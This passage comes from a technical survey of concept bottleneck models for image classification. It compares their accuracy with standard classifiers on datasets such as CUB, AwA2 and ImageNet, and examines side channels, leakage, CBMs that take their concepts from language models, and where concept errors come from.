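
With the full concept lists, the plain CBM was 13 points less accurate than the standard classifier on birds but matched it on animals. The loss in accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task. Many of the 200 bird species differ in only a few details, so a small number of concept mistakes can lead the model to predict the wrong one.

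On CUB, replacing the plain CBM's linear label predictor with a neural network raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.6 to 70.4 per cent. One model that used logical rules scored about 0.5 per cent, no better than guessing among 200 species. Its rules require every listed concept to have the right value, so one wrong concept prediction can invalidate a whole rule. A version of the same model reached 61 per cent with the reduced concept list.

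Shortening the list hurt the plain CBM most. On AwA2, its accuracy fell by more than 23 points, but adding a second label predictor restored it to 97.3 per cent. The selector's choice between the two predictors adds only one yes-or-no piece of information, but this can separate two animals with the same nine concept values, because the predictors can assign different labels to those values. The label then depends partly on an unnamed feature of the image that influenced the selector.

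Galliamov and colleagues also compared CBMs with a standard classifier on AwA2 and on aPY, a collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. Their CBMs use several backbones, so the comparison is less controlled. On AwA2, the standard classifier reached 89.3 per cent, a soft joint CBM reached 87.6 per cent, and two concept models with more elaborate designs both reached 88.4 per cent. On aPY, the soft joint CBM reached 79.7 per cent, against 86.6 per cent for the standard classifier. Penalising surplus image information in the concept layer raised the CBM's accuracy on aPY to as much as 86.0 per cent, so the restriction to concepts accounted for little of the original loss on that dataset.

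### What a side channel costs

Debot and Marra classify CEMs as side-channel models because the concept vectors carry information from the image beyond the concept probabilities. They also count a selector that chooses among logical rules as a side channel. A high score for such a model does not show that the named concepts were enough to make its predictions.

To measure the difference, they run a model in two ways. In the normal mode, the label predictor receives the concepts and the side channel. In the bottleneck mode, they replace the side channel's output with values that do not depend on the image. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images for which both modes give the same label:

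$$\text{SIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{\text{normal}} = \hat{y}_i^{\text{bottleneck}}\big].$$

An SIS of 60 per cent means that disabling the side channel changes the predicted label for 40 per cent of the images. The score measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a model can have a high score and still give many wrong answers.

Debot and Marra tested this on CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with facial attributes as concepts, and on MNIST-Addition, in which a model must add two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both. Some relied on the side channel even in MNIST-Addition, where the concepts contain everything needed for the answer and the label predictor was flexible enough to use them.

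The researchers then added a training penalty for disagreement between the two modes. One CelebA model used a linear layer to predict whether a person was young. Without the penalty, it reached 84.94 per cent accuracy, but many of its largest weights were on unnamed side-channel values. With the penalty, it reached 84.75 per cent, and its largest weights were on concepts such as grey hair. Much of the model's reliance on the side channel without the penalty had therefore added almost nothing to its accuracy.

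The trade-off was harder on the digit task, where models with simple label predictors could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. For example, if the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two concepts can express the rule. A network can compute the answer earlier and pass it to a linear layer through the side channel. The prediction then depends on the side channel even though no concept is missing.

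More flexible label predictors avoided this problem. With the penalty, they solved the digit task accurately without relying on the side channel, but a person cannot easily follow how a neural network combines the concepts. The tests did not include CUB, where the plain CBM's 13-point deficit suggests that removing side channels from bird models could reduce accuracy far more than it did on CelebA.

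### Why scores from different papers are not comparable

The reported accuracy of a basic soft CBM on CUB varies by almost 13 percentage points across papers. Koh and colleagues obtained 80.1 per cent with joint training, Saralajew and colleagues 72.6 per cent, Galliamov and colleagues 70.8 per cent and Park 67.5 per cent. Most differences between designs within a single paper are smaller than this.

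Training time explains part of the difference. When Galliamov and colleagues trained their soft joint CBM for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, its accuracy rose from 70.8 to 79.5 per cent, close to the original result. Concept accuracy barely changed, from 95.6 to 95.7 per cent, so the gain did not come from recognising the listed attributes more reliably.

The backbone also affects accuracy. With 100 passes, the same researchers obtained 70.8 per cent with Inception and 68.3 per cent with ResNet-18. Differences between papers can be larger. On AwA2, their standard classifier reached 89.3 per cent, while that of De Santis and colleagues reached 97.6 per cent with DINOv2 features. A concept model with a strong backbone can therefore beat another paper's standard classifier even if its bottleneck reduces accuracy.

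Cropping changes how difficult the images are to classify. Some experiments use the full photograph, while others crop it to a box around the bird, which removes much of the background and makes the bird larger. Saralajew and colleagues used full photographs for their joint CBM and CEM but cropped images for other models in the same paper.

They also trained the same models on the same 112 concepts using the original instance-level labels instead of the class-level ones. The CEM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 67.5 per cent, and the joint CBM's from 72.6 to 58.2 per cent. The instance-level labels are noisier and, unlike the class-level labels, do not act as a code for the species.

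The choice of concepts can matter more than their number. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks the concepts and trains label predictors on progressively longer parts of the list. Trained sequentially, the model reached 72.1 per cent on CUB with the top 16 concepts and 73.8 per cent with all 112. De Santis and colleagues shortened the list by keeping whole groups of attributes instead of ranking individual concepts, and the plain CBM lost 14 points.

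Papers also split the images differently between training and testing. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that the random split used for an earlier model could let test images influence the choice of the final model, which would inflate its score. The paper therefore reports results from rerunning that model on CUB's official split.

Some tables mix new results with numbers copied from earlier papers. Park took the autoregressive model's score of 69.2 per cent from previous work, while Galliamov and colleagues list 76.1 per cent for the same design. A difference between two models in such a table can come from the experimental setup rather than the models.

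### The gap to stronger standard classifiers

The standard classifiers of Koh and colleagues and De Santis and colleagues identify about 82 per cent of CUB birds, while Galliamov and colleagues report 91.9 per cent for a classifier trained only on species labels. The CEM with DINOv2 features has the highest score of any concept model in these papers, at 81.8 per cent, about ten points below Galliamov and colleagues' classifier. The best concept model without a side channel is a soft joint CBM trained for 1,000 passes with the information penalty, at 81.0 per cent.

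Differences in backbone, training time and images can all contribute to this gap of ten or eleven points, so it does not isolate the accuracy lost by predicting through concepts. In the matched comparisons on CUB, the original joint CBM loses 2.4 points, a hard CBM on DINOv2 features loses 13.1 points, and a CEM loses none, though the CEM's vectors also carry information that the concept names do not describe.

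## Accuracy without human concept labels

Many recent CBMs take their concepts from other AI models, because most image collections have no concept labels. On some datasets, these CBMs are within one percentage point of a standard classifier's accuracy. But several of these designs stay almost as accurate when researchers replace the concepts with meaningless words, so their accuracy is less informative than that of CBMs trained on human labels.

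### Building the model

Suppose a developer wants to classify birds and has photographs labelled only by species. The developer asks a language model such as GPT-3 to list visible features that help to recognise each species. For a crow, the list might include "black feathers" and "a thick black bill". The developer then merges the lists for all species and removes near-duplicates and any phrase that contains a species name.

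A vision-language model then scores every concept on every photograph. CLIP, the usual choice, has an image encoder $E_I$ and a text encoder $E_T$, which turn pictures and phrases into vectors of the same length. The score of phrase $t_j$ on image $x$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$c_j = \frac{E_I(x) \cdot E_T(t_j)}{\|E_I(x)\|\,\|E_T(t_j)\|}.$$

The score is high when the vectors point in similar directions. It is not a probability that the concept is present.

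Finally, the developer fits a linear layer that predicts the species from the scores. The list may contain thousands of concepts, so the training objective includes a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac1n \sum_{i} L_Y\big(Wc^{(i)} + b;\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda\Big(\alpha\|W\|_1 + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\|W\|_2^2\Big).$$

The term $\|W\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and penalizing it can make some weights exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer concepts in use. No step needs human concept labels, although the last step still needs the species labels.

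### From post-hoc CBMs to VLG-CBM

Three early designs, all published in 2023, rely on CLIP's scores. The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou adds a concept layer to a trained network. Its concepts can come from labelled examples or, with CLIP, from phrases in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. One version also has a side channel of unnamed neurons that recovers some of the lost accuracy.

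LaBo, short for "Language in a Bottle", takes its concepts from a language model and selects a varied subset that helps tell the classes apart. Its linear layer works directly on CLIP's scores, so CLIP has to process every new image and cannot be replaced with another backbone.

The Label-free CBM works with any backbone. It learns a linear map from the backbone's features to the concept scores, using CLIP's scores on the training images as the target. It no longer needs CLIP after training.

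CLIP compares a phrase with the whole image, so it can give high scores to things that are not visible. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) found in *CHOQOLATE* that CLIP's score for "tail" rises on photographs that show only a cat's face, because its scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" are strongly correlated. The language model can also suggest concepts that no photograph can show. *VLG-CBM* points out that the Label-free CBM's concepts include "loud music".

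VLG-CBM (2024) replaces CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text queries. The detector searches each training image for the concepts listed for its class and draws a box around each one it finds. The developer discards boxes with low confidence, along with any concept the detector never finds. Each image then has a label of 0 or 1 for every remaining concept, and the network learns to predict these labels as in an ordinary sequential CBM. The network also trains on images cropped to a single box and labelled only with that box's concept.

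This procedure leaks some information about the class into the concept labels, because the detector searches only for concepts listed for the image's true class. If the language model lists "black wings" for crows but not for blackbirds, every blackbird is labeled as not having black wings, so the "black wings" label partly indicates whether the bird is a crow.

### Discovering the concepts first

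A concept list written in advance may include features that the backbone cannot detect. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, therefore extract concepts from CLIP's image encoder and name them afterwards. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active units. For an image vector $a$, it computes

$$\hat{a} = W_D^\top\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^\top a),$$

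where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\|\hat{a} - a\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^\top a)\|_1.$$

The middle layer has many more units than $a$ has numbers, but the penalty keeps most units at zero for any one image. Each unit adds its own fixed vector to the reconstruction. The unit's name is the word whose CLIP text vector is closest to this vector, out of 20,000 common English words.

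They trained the autoencoder once, on a general image collection, and reused its units for several classification tasks. The table compares the result with a standard classifier, here a linear probe trained to predict the label. All the models use the same CLIP image encoder. ImageNet contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and CIFAR-100 contains very small pictures in 100 classes.

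| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 80.2% | 55.1% | 83.1% |
| Discover-then-Name | 79.5% | 55.1% | 82.1% |
| LaBo | 78.9% | not reported | 81.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.4% | 50.6% | 77.4% |

Using the discovered concepts reduced accuracy by at most one point, but their names are less reliable. In a user study, people found that the images activating an autoencoder unit had more in common than those activating one of CLIP's own neurons. However, units whose vectors were far from every word often had no clear meaning. When the researchers removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, units that detect bridges received names such as "prague" and "lisbon". The tests did not include CUB, and Rao and colleagues suggest that fine-grained tasks may benefit from a larger autoencoder trained on more data.

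An autoencoder can supply thousands of concepts, far more than a person can check. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, select a small set for each task by imitating a "teacher", a standard classifier on the same backbone. The procedure adds one concept at a time:

1. Fit the concepts selected so far to the teacher's outputs by least squares. The part they fail to explain is the residual $R$.
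2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the regions that influence the teacher but not the current concept model.
3. Shortlist the concepts that are active in those regions, and add the one with the highest score $\|c_j^\top R\| / \|c_j\|$, where $c_j$ holds concept $j$'s values on all images.
4. Retrain the concept model, and stop if it is close enough to the teacher or has stopped improving.

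On ten easy ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped the model recognise chainsaws. The fifteenth added the concept of small spheres, which helped it recognise golf balls.

The final label predictor trains on randomly shortened versions of the concept list, so it can classify easy images using fewer concepts. It reached 90 per cent confidence on a photograph of a gorilla after two concepts, and 95 per cent confidence on a photograph of a polar bear after 14.

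Averaged over six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 concepts and was 0.4 points less accurate than its teacher. Choosing concepts at random required 231 concepts and was 2.1 points less accurate. Skin lesions were the hardest case, and the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90 per cent of its own full accuracy. Stammer and colleagues caution that the method selects concepts for agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a misleading cue, the concept model will too.

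### CBM-Suite and the importance of the backbone

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest accuracies for CBMs without human concept labels. Its framework, CBM-Suite, uses a small non-linear network to predict a vision-language model's concept scores. It then trains the label predictor on the true labels and, through distillation, on the outputs of a linear probe.

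| Dataset | Label-free CBM | LaBo | CBM-Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 74.31% | 81.00% | 86.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.13% | 86.82% | 92.50% |
| Places365 | 43.68% | not reported | 54.64% |
| ImageNet | 71.95% | 83.97% | 81.56% |

The methods used different backbones, so these figures do not show that CBM-Suite is better. Tapli and colleagues copied the scores for LaBo and the Label-free CBM from the original papers, and used the best combination of backbone and vision-language model for their own method. The backbone behind their CUB score is also unclear, because the main text lists ResNet-18, which they had already fine-tuned on CUB, while the supplement lists the much stronger Perception Encoder.

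On Places365, CBM-Suite reached 54.64 per cent accuracy with Perception Encoder but only 35.44 per cent with ResNet-50 and a different vision-language model. The lower score is eight points below the Label-free CBM's published result.

With ResNet-50 as the shared backbone, CBM-Suite reached 85.47 per cent accuracy on ImageNet100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 91.30 per cent for a linear probe. On Places365, CBM-Suite reached 35.44 per cent and the linear probe 47.33 per cent. Without distillation, CBM-Suite's accuracy fell to 82.27 per cent on ImageNet100 and 33.64 per cent on Places365.

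These gaps of about six and twelve points also depend on the model that scores the concepts. Both results used a vision-language model called SAIL. Replacing it with another, SigLIP, shrank the gap on ImageNet100 to 1.2 points. With Perception Encoder as the backbone and SigLIP scoring the concepts, CBM-Suite reached 96.14 per cent accuracy and the linear probe 96.56 per cent.

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) compares LaBo with a linear probe on CUB, using a single CLIP backbone. LaBo with 400 concepts reached 65.13 per cent accuracy and the linear probe 71.68 per cent. This loss of 6.6 points is larger than that of the original joint CBM with human-labelled concepts, but about half that of the hard CBM on DINOv2 features.

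### How two linear layers collapse into one

A small accuracy gap is reassuring only if the prediction depends on what the concepts mean. Tapli and colleagues show that this dependence can be missing in post-hoc CBMs, Label-free CBMs and VLG-CBM. These models compute concept scores as weighted sums of the backbone's features, then compute the label from weighted sums of those scores.

Let $z$ be the $d$ features from a frozen backbone. The concept layer and the label predictor compute

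$$c = W_c z + b_c, \qquad s = W_f c + b_f,$$

where $c$ contains $k$ concept scores and $s$ contains one score per class. Substituting $c$ into the second equation gives

$$s = W_f W_c\, z + (W_f b_c + b_f) = Wz + b.$$

This is the formula for a linear probe, with $W = W_f W_c$. The concepts have dropped out of the calculation.

As with the random concepts in the theorem from *VLG-CBM*, the label predictor can reproduce any linear probe $W^*$ exactly if there are at least as many concepts as features and the rows of $W_c$ point in enough different directions. It only needs the weights

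$$W_f = W^* (W_c^\top W_c)^{-1} W_c^\top,$$

because multiplying them by $W_c$ gives back $W^*$.

For example, suppose a backbone outputs two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and only $z_1$ distinguishes crows from gulls. A developer chooses two irrelevant concepts, "magistrate" and "fifth", whose scores happen to be $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. The label predictor can recover $z_1$ by averaging the two scores. The model then classifies the birds perfectly, but its explanations are based on the scores for "magistrate" and "fifth".

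The ImageNet100 concept list has 4,751 entries, more than twice the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, so the list places little limit on the label predictor. A penalty on the weights does limit it, because the label predictor may need many concepts to rebuild one useful feature. The original CBM of Koh and colleagues is less exposed to this problem. Its training on concept labels changes the backbone, and only 112 scores reach the label predictor.

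CBM-Suite puts a ReLU inside the concept layer:

$$c = W_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z).$$

The label scores are now $W_f W_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)$, which no longer simplifies to a linear function of $z$. But $W_f$ and $W_2$ still merge into one matrix, so the label predictor can still bypass the named scores and use the hidden values $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)$. However, the network learned those hidden values by predicting the concept scores, so a poor choice of concepts should make them less useful.

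### Tests with meaningless concepts

Tapli and colleagues tested this with two lists of irrelevant concepts. One contained 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "hboxpfschan", and the other contained words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes" and "record". A linear CBM reached over 85 per cent accuracy on ImageNet100 with either list. With relevant concepts, it reached 88 per cent without distillation and 90 per cent with it.

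With the ReLU, switching from relevant to irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Adding the ReLU also lowered accuracy, from 87.96 to 82.27 per cent with relevant concepts and no distillation.

The non-linear layer makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of concepts. With irrelevant concepts, accuracy drops by 25 points but is still about 60 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for guessing among 100 classes. A vision-language model's score for even a random string varies from image to image, and the network can learn from that variation. Tapli and colleagues say that their distilled models need further tests for leakage.

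Wang and Paschke ran a similar test on one CLIP backbone with 512 features, comparing LaBo's concepts with the same number of random dictionary phrases.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Linear probe | LaBo | Random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 400 | 71.68% | 65.13% | 52.23% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 75.25% | 69.86% | 68.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 94.59% | 90.93% | 89.20% |

Relevant concepts added 13 points on CUB but only one or two on the other datasets, which cover more general categories. A high score on a general dataset is therefore especially weak evidence that a model's concepts are meaningful.

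The concept flow model arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own concepts. For example, it may first separate animals from vehicles and then use concepts about ears and whiskers to separate cats from other animals. An ordinary CBM used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to classify a photograph of a cat. On CUB, the tree matched LaBo's accuracy, at 65.68 per cent, while using an average of 109 concepts per species instead of 358. With random phrases in place of the concepts, its accuracy fell to 47.08 per cent, a larger drop than the ordinary CBM's.

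### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Another way to make meaningless concepts less useful is to restrict how many the label predictor may combine. *VLG-CBM* proposes comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[(W_f)_{ij} \neq 0\big].$$

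Here $C$ is the number of classes. With hundreds of concepts per class, the label predictor can rebuild the backbone's features from almost any list of concepts, so accuracy mostly reflects the backbone. With only five per class, each concept score has to be informative by itself. The shorter list is also easier for a person to read.

The limit can reverse the ranking of two models. Without it, Rao and colleagues found that LaBo beat the Label-free CBM on ImageNet by 68.9 to 67.5 per cent, using CLIP's ResNet-50. With the same backbone and a limit of five concepts per class, *VLG-CBM* reports 24.27 per cent for LaBo and 52.88 per cent for the Label-free CBM. LaBo was not designed for the limit, so the VLG-CBM researchers had to fit a new sparse layer to its concept scores.

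On CUB, the results depend on the backbone as well:

| CUB, five concepts per class | CLIP ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 trained on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Random concept layer | 25.37% | 68.91% |
| Label-free CBM | 31.35% | 53.51% |
| LaBo | 41.97% | not possible |
| VLG-CBM | 60.38% | 75.79% |

With ResNet-18, an untrained concept layer with random weights beat the Label-free CBM by 15 points. This backbone had already learned to distinguish the 200 species, so even random mixtures of its features contain much of the information needed to identify them. The random layer remained accurate when the number of concepts was limited, so VLG-CBM's 75.79 per cent should be compared with the random layer's 68.91 per cent rather than with guessing.

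The way VLG-CBM labels concepts may also raise its accuracy. The detector searches only for concepts listed for an image's true class, so a concept can partly encode one species, and five such concepts may be enough to identify it.

The limit also matters for explanations, because many tools show a user only the five concepts with the most influence. When the researchers removed all but the five largest weights for each species, the Label-free CBM changed its prediction for 49 per cent of CUB images and LaBo for 81 per cent. A user who saw only five concepts would have missed much of what determined those predictions. VLG-CBM, which was already limited to about five, changed its prediction for 0.12 per cent of images.

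### How well machine-made labels match human ones

Accuracy on the final label cannot show whether a model correctly detects a concept such as "black wings". In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) checked this directly by comparing concept labels from three AI models with existing human labels. The paper calls the human labels expert annotations, although non-expert crowdworkers labelled CUB.

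The table gives precision and then recall, each averaged over concepts. Precision is the share of the machine's "present" labels that match the human ones, and recall is the share of the human "present" labels that the machine also labelled "present". LLaVA is a vision-language model that answers questions about images. Shapes3D contains computer-drawn scenes of simple coloured objects.

| Labelling model | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3D |
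|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

No model was best on all three datasets. All the models did badly on Shapes3D, even though its concepts are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that its artificial scenes differ too much from the images the models were trained on.

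Grounding DINO's excellent result on CUB may overstate how well it recognises parts of birds. VLG-CBM usually has the detector search only for concepts listed for the true species. CUB's class-level labels mark all of those concepts as present, so a detector that always reported "present" would have perfect precision under this procedure.

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) then measured the concepts that complete CBMs learn. They gave every model CUB's 112 concepts instead of a list from a language model. They scored the concepts by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over "present" and "absent". About 80 per cent of the labels are "absent", so a model that always answered "absent" would score about 0.44.

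| Model on CUB | Concept F1 | Species F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBM trained on all human labels | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| LaBo | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The Label-free CBM predicted the species almost as well as the CBM with human concept labels, but its concept predictions were barely better than answering "absent" every time. VLG-CBM predicted concepts much better but species less well. On CelebA, where the task was to predict gender, the Label-free CBM had a label F1 of 0.99 but a concept F1 of only 0.58, compared with 0.96 and 0.77 for the CBM with human concept labels.

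The species scores are lower than those in the original papers, partly because the label predictor had only 112 concepts to use, while the language models' lists can contain up to ten thousand. LaBo was at a further disadvantage because its backbone was the only one not trained on CUB.

The two papers report different values for another measure of concept quality, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that an image with a concept scores higher than an image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For the Label-free CBM on CUB, the 2025 paper reports 0.25 and the 2026 paper reports 0.45. The exact values are therefore uncertain, but both papers report a much higher AUC for VLG-CBM than for LaBo and the Label-free CBM.

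### Adding a few human labels

A small number of human labels can recover much of the lost accuracy. Debole and colleagues combined them with a vision-language model in a hybrid called VH-CBM. People label the concepts in a few images. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical method, then predicts the concepts in new images from labelled images with similar features and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

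The researchers started with 40 labelled CUB images and added 60 at a time, using the uncertainty estimates to decide which concepts to label. With 340 images, or 7 per cent of the training set, the hybrid reached a concept F1 of 0.82 on CLIP features and 0.89 on features from DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. An ordinary CBM trained on 340 labelled images reached 0.70.

The DINOv3 version scored 0.89, higher than the 0.86 of the CBM trained on all the human labels. It also predicted the species better, with an F1 of 0.88 against 0.69. However, the CBM trained on human labels used a weaker backbone, ResNet-18, so the difference in backbones may account for much of this advantage.

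The hybrid may also need fewer concept labels on CUB than it would elsewhere, because CUB's labels are set at the class level. A random sample of 340 images would include about 160 of the 200 species, enough to reveal most of the concept table. In a dataset where concepts vary between images, as in the knee x-rays, labeling the same number of images would reveal a much smaller share of the concept labels.

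## Where the errors come from

A CBM can get a label wrong in three ways. Suppose it predicts "crow" for a photograph of a raven. It may have predicted a concept incorrectly, for example by scoring a large bird as medium-sized. It may have predicted every concept correctly but learned the wrong mapping from concepts to labels, with too little weight on size. Or the concept list may leave out size, so that crows and ravens have the same concepts and no label predictor could separate them.

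With CUB's usual class-level labels, wrongly predicted concepts cause nearly all the errors. When each image has its own concept labels, the other causes matter about as much as wrong concept predictions.

### Dividing the errors

Researchers can estimate the size of each source by giving the label predictor the true concepts. Let $A_{\text{pred}}$ be the model's ordinary accuracy and $A_{\text{true}}$ its accuracy with true concepts. Let $A_{\text{best}}$ be the highest accuracy that any label predictor could reach from the true concepts. Then

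$$1 - A_{\text{pred}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{pred}})}_{\text{misread concepts}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{true}})}_{\text{wrong mapping}} + \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{best}})}_{\text{missing concepts}}.$$

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) measured the first two accuracies on CUB with class-level labels, where $A_{\text{best}}$ is 100 per cent because every species has its own row in the concept table. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) did the same with labels for individual images. It used the first 25 CUB species, with all 312 original attributes, and Derm7pt, a set of skin photographs that clinicians labelled for seven signs of melanoma.

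| Dataset and labels | Predicted concepts | True concepts | Due to misread concepts | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, class-level | 74.3% | 99.8% | 25.5 points | 0.2 points |
| CUB, 25 species, instance-level | 39.6% | 70.6% | 31.0 points | 29.4 points |
| Derm7pt, instance-level | 69.0% | 83.8% | 14.8 points | 16.2 points |

The remaining error comes from wrong mappings, missing concepts and mistakes in the concept labels. It almost vanishes with class-level labels because the true concepts then identify the species. The result for 25 species comes from a single training run. Skirzyński and colleagues corrected only images where a correction seemed likely to change the answer, so their figures may somewhat overstate the remaining error.

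The division does not work when a model relies on leakage. On the same 25 species, a Label-free CBM was 84.8 per cent accurate with its own concept scores and 44.5 per cent accurate with the true concepts. The first term of the formula is negative here because the label predictor used information in the scores that the true values lack.

### Why high concept accuracy misleads

The independent CBM of Koh and colleagues got 3.4 per cent of CUB's concepts wrong, or about 3.8 of the 112 per photograph. If the mistakes were statistically independent, only about 2 per cent of photographs would have every concept right. Yet the model identified the species in 76 per cent of photographs. Either the label predictor tolerates a few mistakes, or the mistakes are concentrated in a minority of photographs.

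Concept mistakes do bunch together in a task that Skirzyński and colleagues built, in which a CBM checks completed Sudoku boards. Its 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. On clear images, the model got 97.5 per cent of the concepts right. If mistakes at that rate were independent, about half of the boards would have at least one, but only a quarter did. One misread digit can change the concepts for its row, its column and its block, so mistakes tend to occur together. An awkward pose could similarly cause mistakes in several of a bird's concepts at once.

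The effect of concept mistakes also depends on how they combine. Saralajew and colleagues converted the scores of a concept embedding model (CEM) to 0s and 1s and looked for the closest row in CUB's table of species. The model's concept accuracy of 94.9 per cent implies that its predictions differed from the correct row in about 5.7 concepts per photograph. They differed from the closest row in only 3.9 concepts on average, and that row belonged to the correct species in 70.5 per cent of photographs. In many of the others, the mistakes had made the predictions closer to a different species than to the correct one.

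Small changes in concept accuracy can therefore go with large changes in task accuracy. Park and colleagues retrained their CUB model with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Concept accuracy rose from 96.5 to 97.2 per cent, which is less than one fewer mistake per photograph on average, while species accuracy rose from 74.3 to 79.0 per cent.

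Concept accuracy is also a poor guide to label accuracy across datasets. Park and colleagues' ordinary model predicted concepts far less accurately on the animal dataset AwA2 (78.5 per cent) than on CUB, but its label accuracy was higher on AwA2 (86.5 per cent). AwA2 has only 50 classes, and many of them differ more obviously than two species of sparrow do.

A model can have high concept accuracy and still fail to detect concepts, because most concepts are absent from most images. The AUC, the probability that a photograph with a concept scores higher than one without it, reveals this failure. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM on instance-level labels and measured a concept accuracy of 80.2 per cent but an AUC of only 64.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A second model, which computed each concept score from a small patch of the image, had a lower accuracy of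 74.8 per cent but a higher AUC of 70.2 per cent. This is possible because accuracy depends on where the experimenter sets the cut-off between "present" and "absent", whereas AUC depends only on how the model ranks the photographs.

### When the concept labels are wrong

On CUB, a concept counts as "misread" when the model's prediction disagrees with the class-level table, but the table often disagrees with the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found 82 per cent agreement between the table and the instance-level labels, so the two differ on about 20 of the 112 concepts in an average photograph. The CBMs of Koh and colleagues differ from the table on an average of fewer than four concepts per photograph.

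Some of the disagreement comes from hidden body parts, and it is greater for concepts that are often out of view, such as wing and tail concepts. The majority vote adds to the disagreement by erasing differences within a species. Annotators also made mistakes, and some marked body and tail concepts when only the head was visible.

Annotators' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch. Keeping only the labels that annotators had rated "definitely" removed almost half of the pairs and raised agreement only to about 84 per cent. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the annotator had marked a concept as present and the table listed it as absent.

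A model that described each photograph exactly as its annotator did would thus score about 82 per cent against the table. To score 95 per cent or more, a model must predict features that are typical of the species but may not be visible in the photograph. It must therefore be using other cues to the species, which can enter the concept scores in several ways.

Instance-level labels avoid this problem but contain more noise. A CBM trained on them matched 80.0 per cent of the instance-level test labels and 84.1 per cent of the class-level ones. It matched the class-level labels more closely despite never having trained on them, possibly because training averaged out some of the individual annotators' mistakes.

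Saralajew and colleagues also trained logistic regression, a small neural network and a set of decision trees to predict the species from the 112 true instance-level labels, without any image. The neural network did best, with 37.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. Keeping only the most certain labels made the predictions worse, because it removed useful information along with the noise.

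This 37.5 per cent is a reference point that models could exceed, for three reasons. More careful annotators would produce labels that identify species better. An image model can use differences of degree that a yes-or-no label omits, such as a belly that is only faintly yellow. The classifiers had only about 24 training photographs per species, so a better-trained one might identify species more accurately from the same labels.

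The joint CBM trained on instance-level labels reached 58.2 per cent, about 20 points above the reference. The concepts as annotated do not explain that difference. Some of it may come from legitimate visual detail and the rest from hidden information about the species, but task accuracy does not show how much each contributes.

### Training on mislabelled concepts

Park and colleagues studied the effect of incorrect labels in a controlled experiment by flipping a random share of CUB's class-level concept labels before training. They used the same backbone and linear label predictor as Koh and colleagues.

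| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, misread concepts still caused most of the errors. With 40 per cent flipped, the model had also learned a bad mapping, and it identified only about half of the birds even when given the correct concepts. Its concept accuracy was 85.4 per cent, about the same as it would have scored by answering "absent" every time.

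Rare concepts suffer most from random flips. Take a concept that is present in 10 per cent of photographs. After 40 per cent of its labels flip, the training set marks it as present in

$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 42\%$$

of photographs, and only one in seven of those marks is correct. The damage was accordingly uneven. Park and colleagues classed about 23 per cent of the concepts as susceptible, meaning that they lost more accuracy than average. At the highest noise level, accuracy on the susceptible concepts was 39.6 per cent, while accuracy on the others stayed at 98.6 per cent.

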